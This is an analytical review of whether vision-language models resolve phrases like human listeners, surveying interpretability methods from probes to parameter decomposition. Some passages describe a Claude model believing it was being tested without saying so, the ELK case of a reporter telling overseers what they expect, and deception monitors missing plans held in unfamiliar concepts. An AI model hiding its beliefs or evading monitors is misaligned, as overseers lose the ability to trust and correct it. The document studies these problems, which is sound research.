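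Griffiths and colleagues describe two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible. Others argued that people are less systematic than they had claimed. Later work partly supported Fodor and Pylyshyn, since newer architectures alone didn't solve the problem, and training on perfectly systematic data didn't reliably produce systematic behaviour.

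Large language models can combine ideas that probably never appeared together in training, such as a proof about prime numbers in Shakespearean verse. In one analysis of GPT-2, an early and small model by current standards, about 67 per cent of its sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. Small networks also become more systematic through meta-learning, in which they are trained on many short learning problems. These networks can match people's answers better than a purely symbolic model can, because they take shortcuts, as people do.

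Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbolic processes in the human mind, since networks without built-in symbols now show it. By the same reasoning, a VLM doesn't necessarily find a landmark and then apply a relation just because it handles both "the five below the eight" and "the eight below the five", as the better models do in role-reversal tests.

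Defenders of symbols reply that a network that behaves systematically may have learned to implement a symbolic system. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility and expect the truth to lie between full implementation and no symbols at all. Position IDs support the defenders' view, because they let a model handle a position separately from the item in it, much as a program handles a variable separately from its value.

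Other evidence suggests that the rules inside models are narrower than a symbolic rule would be. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the wording, subject matter or complexity of a task while keeping the task the same. In fewer than half of the pairs tested, a circuit that explained a model's behaviour on one version also explained it on the other. A symbolic rule for "below" should work the same way in "the five below the eight" and "below the eight is a five", but a model may have a partly separate routine for each. Methods for finding circuits can miss shared parts, though, so the result doesn't prove that the routines are separate.

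A mechanism can be compositional and still differ from the one humans use. For example, Haddock's method and inside-out resolution are both compositional but produce different intermediate results. The debate about symbols concerns whether a system has reusable parts, but mirroring human steps also depends on which parts the system has and when it uses them.

### Conditions for mirroring

Neither argument justifies a general expectation about all steps. Together they suggest conditions under which a model should share a particular one.

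The first condition is that the intermediate result is useful for many tasks. Consider questions like "Which card is below the eight of clubs?", with 52 possible landmarks and four relations. A model that learned each combination separately would need 208 associations (52 × 4). A model that finds the landmark and then applies the relation needs only 56 parts (52 + 4). Adding a second relation, as in "the card left of the card below the eight of clubs", raises the number of combinations to 832, but the same 56 parts are enough. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this reasoning with a theorem and identifies task diversity as the main cause of shared representations.

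Reuse does little to favor a human step if the model can reach the answer with less computation, so the second condition is that no such shortcut exists. The third is that the model has a bottleneck like the one that leads people to take the step. Fourth, even when the first three conditions fail, a model can learn a human step by imitation if its training data record people's steps as well as their answers. Finally, the model must have enough layers to carry out the steps.

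| Condition | Prediction for referring expressions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse across tasks | The model encodes the landmark's location in the same way whatever the question | Mostly supports it: position IDs from captions also work in questions |
| No cheap shortcut | The model uses the eight of clubs when there are two fives, and may skip it when there is only one | Untested with cards, but models also skip steps in some factual questions |
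| Shared bottleneck | The model handles objects one by one when it has to list or point at them, but not when it reads the whole phrase at once | Supports the first part; few studies address the second |
| Training on human steps | The human order appears in written steps or predicted gaze, but not necessarily within a forward pass | Supports it for the output; the inside remains mostly unexamined |
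| Enough layers | The model loses track of inner landmarks in long nested phrases unless it writes them down | Mixed: accuracy falls only slightly on long phrases, perhaps because photographs offer shortcuts |

The conditions give different predictions for different parts of the same phrase. In the display with two fives, we have good reason to expect a VLM to find the eight of clubs, because many questions require an object's location and, without the eight, nothing in the phrase distinguishes the fives. We have less reason to expect it to keep both fives as candidates at "hearts" and drop one at "eight", because at the end it can still use every word.

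If VLMs keep and drop candidates in this way without training on human gaze, that would count against the view that fading speech explains the human habit, and next-word prediction would be a likely cause. Researchers could test this by comparing two versions of one model, one trained to predict whole captions from pictures and the other trained only on answers to questions. If prediction is the cause, the first version should represent the ten and the eight of clubs more clearly at the words "below the".

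## What follows for interpretability methods that assume human-like structure

If a VLM shares some human steps and not others, a method that looks only for human steps will miss part of the model's computation or describe it wrongly. Some methods start from a concept people have already named, such as a landmark, while others first divide the model into parts and then try to name them. The table sorts these methods by their assumptions.

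| Method | What it assumes | Grade of mirroring it needs | Error if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept probe | The model's state encodes a concept that people chose | Presence, or use if the concept is to explain the answer | Researchers mistake a by-product for a step |
| Concept bottleneck | Human concepts carry enough information for the task | None beforehand, because the builders impose the concepts | The named scores carry hidden extra information |
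| Test of a hand-written procedure | The model computes the procedure's variables | Use, and order if the procedure has one | Researchers credit the model with a procedure it doesn't run |
| Sparse autoencoder | A state is the sum of a few directions with human labels | Presence | A label fits some of a direction's activity and misleads about the rest |
| Translation into text | Words can express what the state encodes | Presence | The text describes steps the model didn't take |
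| New words and extracted concepts | People can learn the model's concept from examples | None | A word changes the output but names nothing inside the model |
| Parameter decomposition | The model has separable parts and uses few of them at a time | None | The method divides a computation that has no real parts |

### A probe for "landmark found"

Suppose researchers want to know whether a VLM has found the landmark by the time it reaches "eight" in the card phrase. In the display with one eight, that word identifies the landmark. In the display where the eight of spades replaces the ten of clubs, two possible landmarks remain. The researchers label the first display "landmark found" and the second "not found", then train a probe on the model's states at "eight". The probe classifies 95 per cent of new displays correctly.

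The model may have identified the eight of clubs, or it may only have encoded that the picture contains just one eight. It may also have identified the card but computed its answer in another way, such as by comparing, at the last token, every pair of cards with the whole phrase. The probe would score 95 per cent in all three cases, because its labels come from the researchers' idea of how the phrase works.

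Removing the direction that the probe reads, or swapping in another card's location, could help to separate these cases.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that tests all pairs of cards at once may have no state that corresponds to "landmark found". The probe would then fail, and a researcher might conclude that the model can't resolve the phrase, even though the model resolves it well by other means.

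*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, by Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), addresses the gap between presence and use by measuring what each unit contributes to the output. In its simplest form, the contribution of unit *j* is

*c*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ × ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ,

where *h*ⱼ is the unit's activity and the second factor is how much the output score *y* changes when that activity changes slightly. A unit with an activity of 6 and no effect on *y* contributes 0. A unit with an activity of 2 and an effect of −1.5 contributes −3, so it counts against the answer even though it is active. A probe could read a concept from either unit.

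The researchers mostly used a more stable version of this measure, then grouped units that tend to contribute together. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activity was, at every layer. Groups based on contributions also worked better for controlling the network. Removing 2 per cent of the units, chosen from two such groups, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. ResNet-50 doesn't process phrases, so we can't infer from this how much of a VLM's activity is irrelevant to its answers. But the results show that a method that measures only activity can miss a lot about which units affect the output.

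A probe can be useful for some purposes even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends probes as a first check for harmful behaviour because they reuse activity the model already computes, and so add little computation. Such a monitor only has to give a warning at the right times. But the information it detects may stop predicting the behaviour in situations that the training examples didn't cover.

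### Building the concepts in

Instead of looking for human concepts, developers can force a model to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and others introduced in 2020, one part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and another part predicts the answer from that list alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*),  *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

To identify birds, for example, the network first scores attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those scores. If the wing colour score is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

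A concept bottleneck model for cards could list each card's rank, suit and place, then choose the target from that list. The model has to use the list, but the scores in it can carry information beyond their labels because they are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no. For example, a network could learn to give "eight" a score of 0.97 when the card has a five below it and 0.93 when it doesn't. A person would read both scores as "eight", but the second part of the network could get the answer from the difference. Mahinpei and others found this kind of leakage in 2021. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage, but can reduce accuracy if the human concepts leave out something the task needs.

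Dong and colleagues trained a model to draw boxes around landmarks before drawing one around the target. This model resembles a loose bottleneck. It writes out human steps, but it can still look at the whole image when it draws the last box, so finding the boy may not depend on the boxes for the car and the dog.

### Hypotheses that experiments can refute

Researchers often defend human concepts as starting points. They need some initial hypothesis about how a model resolves "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs", and the human procedure is an obvious candidate. If the hypothesis is wrong, an intervention should show that. Google DeepMind's team likewise recommends using tools to suggest explanations, then carefully trying to falsify them.

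This defence is convincing when different hypotheses predict different results. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments with letters inside shapes, a finished answer, a location and a request for a heart would each have produced a different letter. The researchers considered human-like ideas, such as looking for a shape, but the results could have contradicted any of them.

A test is weaker when only one of its possible outcomes would count as interesting. Sun and Toneva call methods that begin with candidate algorithms "top-down", and point out that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model runs the algorithm. As we saw with causal abstraction, a flexible enough map can fit almost any procedure. There is also no systematic way to find candidates, and for complex tasks it may be hard to think of even one.

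"Bottom-up" methods, which find the active components first and interpret them afterwards, also have this problem. Sun and Toneva cite work by Méloux and others in which one algorithm could match several circuits and one circuit could match several algorithms. The choice of interpretation therefore still depends partly on what the researcher finds natural.

Refuting a hypothesis also doesn't produce one that nobody has thought of. Suppose that swapping the landmark's location produces the predicted card in 70 per cent of trials. If the model names the same unexpected card in most of the other trials, it is probably doing something else rather than making random errors, and those answers are the best clue to what that is. Reporting which wrong predictions a procedure makes, as well as how many, would make human hypotheses safer to use.

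### Parts first, names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's state *h* from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Df* + *d*.

The columns of *D* are the directions, and the entries of *f*, which researchers call features, are how strongly each direction is active. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ, so that the copy is accurate and most features are zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help.

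Researchers introduce human-like structure mainly when they label a feature. Suppose one feature is active at the word "clubs" whenever the eight of clubs is in the upper right of the picture. A researcher who has only used such pictures could label it "eight of clubs", "black card" or "upper right". Williams and colleagues recommend separating a representation's vehicle, the internal activity, from its content, what that activity stands for. The autoencoder finds a candidate vehicle. To establish the content, the researchers would have to move the card, change its suit and check that the feature's effect on the answer changes accordingly.

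The features a method finds also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may contain a single feature for eights, while a larger one may have separate features for the eight of clubs and the eight of hearts. Many researchers treat this "feature splitting" as a defect, because it leaves them without a principled way to find the model's real features. Williams and colleagues, who reject the idea of one true decomposition, disagree. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the true level. Similarly, the coarse feature might be better for predicting when a model confuses two eights, and the finer ones for predicting which card it names.

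This pluralism lets researchers choose between descriptions that all predict what the model does, but it doesn't justify a description that fails to. If a model has a feature for the eight of clubs but never uses it to find the five, the description "the model finds the landmark first" is false at any level of detail that includes this step.

Sparse autoencoders also copy a layer's state imperfectly. In a 2024 comment, Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing one layer's state with the best autoencoders' copy made a language model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but whatever the copy misses has no features and so no labels, and it could easily include computation that doesn't fit human categories.

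There can still be too many features to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that even a short conversation can activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. They tried averaging the model's states over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95, rather than 88, as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged states was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

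When another language model compared the two sets of features as descriptions of a turn, it preferred the averaged ones 77 per cent of the time. But when it used them to identify the right turn from a set of ten, it succeeded only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features. Averaging brings the description closer to what a person would say about the conversation but loses detail. It also erases the order in which things happened, so we couldn't use the averaged features to learn whether a model found the eight of clubs before the five.

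### Perhaps the neurons were readable all along

Autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata favours studying a network's own neurons over starting with "a list of hypothesized features" to extract.

Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. With newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. These estimates depend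 on how much weight one gives to weak activity and on what counts as one job, as the essay acknowledges.

If this is right, researchers need fewer assumptions to find a model's parts, but those parts may not be human-like. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person can follow that history, but nobody sorts text this way. Even if a VLM had a separate neuron for each playing card, it could still compare all the cards in parallel.

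Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without further training. They chose neurons by the text that activated them and by their effect on the output. These neurons mostly detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model about as well as trained methods did. So human labels still help with detection, even when the neurons are readable without them.

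### Turning activity into text

A label is usually a few words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have a language model write a whole description instead. Their method uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser *V* receives a state *h* and writes a text about it.
2. The reconstructor *R* receives only the text and tries to rebuild the state.
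3. Training rewards both when the rebuilt state *R*(*V*(*h*)) is close to *h*.

The text has to contain information about the state because the reconstructor has nothing else to work from. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable to people or faithful to the model's computation. Even so, in three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions read as plausible accounts and became more informative during training. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

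For the card phrase, the verbaliser might write, "The model has found the eight of clubs on the right and is looking at the card below it." The reconstructor may need only "eight of clubs", "right" and "below" to rebuild the state. If so, the story connecting them could be wrong without making the reconstruction worse. The verbaliser might supply such a story because it is a language model trained on many accounts of how people find things. These stories can sound natural, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its own addition by describing carrying the one.

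Researchers could use the reconstructor to check a description. They could change "right" to "left" in the text, rebuild the state, put it back into the model and see whether the model now names the card on the lower left. They could also delete the claim that the model is looking below the eight. If the rebuilt state hardly changes, the claim carried little information. These edits would test whether each part of the description is present in the state and whether the model uses it. They would test the order of steps only if repeated at several layers.

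Other tools read out single concepts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a state by a matrix that summarises how small changes at that layer affect the model's later computation, and produces a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in another of the *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts states into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. A better lens could show whether Llama 3 skips the director when it gives a film's year, or stores the director's name in a form that the logit lens can't read.

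The J-lens is part of research in which Anthropic reports finding a "global workspace" in Claude, a set of internal thoughts that don't appear in the output. The name comes from a theory of human consciousness. Such a workspace would help methods that translate activity into words, because part of the model's thinking would already be in a suitable form. But a lens that outputs words will find whatever is closest to words, so it can't be used to measure how much of the computation takes place elsewhere.

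### When the model has no such concept

Translation is hardest when the model's concepts don't match ours. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, made this problem well known. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may indicate that the diamond is gone, but people who see only the camera image would think it was still there.

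One could train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training examples have to be cases where people know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on them:

- A direct translator works out what the AI knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera image would believe, and says that.

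The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when the reporter matters most. The direct translator is also harder to specify if the AI doesn't represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults.

The probe for "landmark found" is a harmless version of the same problem. If a VLM scores all pairs of cards together, there may be no particular moment when it finds the landmark. A reporter trained on human judgements would still answer "yes" at "eight" or "clubs", because a person would have found the landmark by then. Its answers would match the labels perfectly but describe the human listener rather than the model. Interventions help more here than in the diamond case, because researchers know the right card and can check what the model does when they change its state.

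It is unclear whether this problem gets worse as models improve. In 2019, Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones have confused abstractions because they can't quite represent the right concepts. Abstractions would become clearer as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien beyond that point, as models find better concepts than the ones people use.

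Cammarata's results count against part of this. The improved image models varied in size by a factor of 300, and people could read all of them. The smaller models had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these concepts weren't confused. The confusion in the original InceptionV1 seems to have come more from its architecture than from a lack of ability. Audits of models with up to trillions of parameters also found mostly readable neurons, so there is no sign yet of a general shift toward alien concepts. But a readable neuron is only one part of a computation, and people choose what to call it.

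The conjecture is about concepts, and a model may use those concepts in steps that differ from a person's. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers, it used intermediate results that people understand but combined them in an unfamiliar way. A method that checks only whether each concept has a human name would rate this computation as human-like.

### Learning the machine's concepts

People can also learn new concepts from a model. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, makes a good test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Earlier work with probes had found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and others (2023) looked for concepts that people didn't have:

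1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it rejected, and found directions in its activity that distinguish the two.
2. They kept directions that were important in AlphaZero's own games but not in human ones.
3. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions.
4. They showed such positions, with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters.

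The grandmasters solved new positions of the same kind better than they had before. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concept and how much from practice with this sort of puzzle. Still, the grandmasters could apparently learn a concept that no human player had named, so "alien" concepts may often be unfamiliar rather than incomprehensible. We can't estimate how often from this experiment, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that were hard to teach.

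Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) similarly argue that our existing vocabulary isn't enough to understand AI, and that we should invent words for machines' concepts. To make such a word, they add a new token to a language model and train only its input vector, using example answers that do or don't have some property. They made one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes answers more varied.

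This method doesn't require human-like structure, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Training can produce any vector that leads to the desired answers, so a word that works needn't correspond to a concept the model was already using. In later work, Hewitt and others found that some ordinary words had the same effect on a model as a new word, although people see no connection between their meanings. One could train a word for a VLM that means "the card whose neighbour above settles the choice". If it worked, we would know that the model can respond to this idea, but not whether it uses the idea when it reads "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs".

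### Dividing up the parameters

Probes, autoencoders and lenses all examine activity. Parameter decomposition divides up the fixed numbers that produce it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern, *v*, in its input and writes another, *u*, to its output. If the input contains nothing in the direction of *v*, the piece does nothing. For example, with *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 1), the input (5, 0) activates only the first piece.

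The training looks for pieces that add up to the original parameters and are as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary for any given input. Pieces count as unnecessary only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged, and the method searches for the combinations that change it most. Testing the removal of all of them at once is not enough, because their effects can cancel. If two pieces add 4 and −4 to the same score, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 4.

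This method uses no human concepts. The researchers say they don't start with strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, but they do assume that the network is modular, meaning that it uses different parts for different inputs. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, they found pieces that people could interpret and that split less than the features of comparable methods. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by certain forms of verbs like "is". They also used what they learned to edit the model's parameters by hand and change its predictions about emotions.

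Many of the pieces in the attention layers extend over several heads, but the experiments with VLMs mostly treat a head as a unit. The 16 binding heads that look separate could share a few mechanisms, which might change the number of steps counted between phrase and answer. This may not apply to the VLMs, though, because they are roughly 30 to 500 times larger than this model and also process images.

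The assumption of modularity may also fail. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) treats modularity as a property that some networks lack. The researchers divided classifiers into smaller components and checked whether the recombined version still agreed with the original on borderline inputs, where a small change to the input can change the answer. Language models mostly passed, while vision models often failed. The components in this study correspond to classes of answers, not to steps such as finding a landmark, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Still, it suggests caution about the vision encoder of a VLM, where a bad division could still leave overall accuracy high.

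Sun and Toneva compare networks without reference to human steps, testing only whether two models use the same algorithm. Besides their hand-built networks, they compared trained language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They made variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for this task. Similarity scores, out of 1, were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

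If such a comparison worked for VLMs, researchers could learn whether what they found by tracing a small model largely holds for a large one they haven't traced. But they would first need to know which parts of the large model don't matter for the task, and finding that out already takes a lot of analysis.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes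 work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They are urgently needed partly because models are solving more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written steps may reveal less about what it is doing.

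Language models learn from human text and have to produce more of it, so many of their states should be easy to connect with words whatever procedure they use. Successfully translating those states into words therefore doesn't show that models think like people. Failing to give a complete account of a model's computation doesn't show that they think differently either, because a familiar procedure can still be hard to describe in full. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL can find a named shape and read its letter even when researchers block one of its usual routes. A complete account would have to cover every route, even if they all involved the same human-like steps of finding the shape and then reading the letter.

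The update is better evidence about what different uses of interpretability require. Google DeepMind's team wants to gather evidence that a model did something wrong in a particular case, and doesn't expect to prove that a model is safe in general. Human concepts suit the narrower aim. Suppose we describe a vision-language model as having confused the eight of clubs with the eight of spades. If correcting that part of its state corrects the answer, our description is a useful explanation of the error, even if we don't understand the rest of the computation.

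Methods that assume human-like structure are much less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. A monitor may find no sign of the concept its designers called "deception" because the model isn't deceiving anyone, or because the model represents its plan using different concepts. The designers can reduce the risk of missing deception by testing the monitor on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to include.
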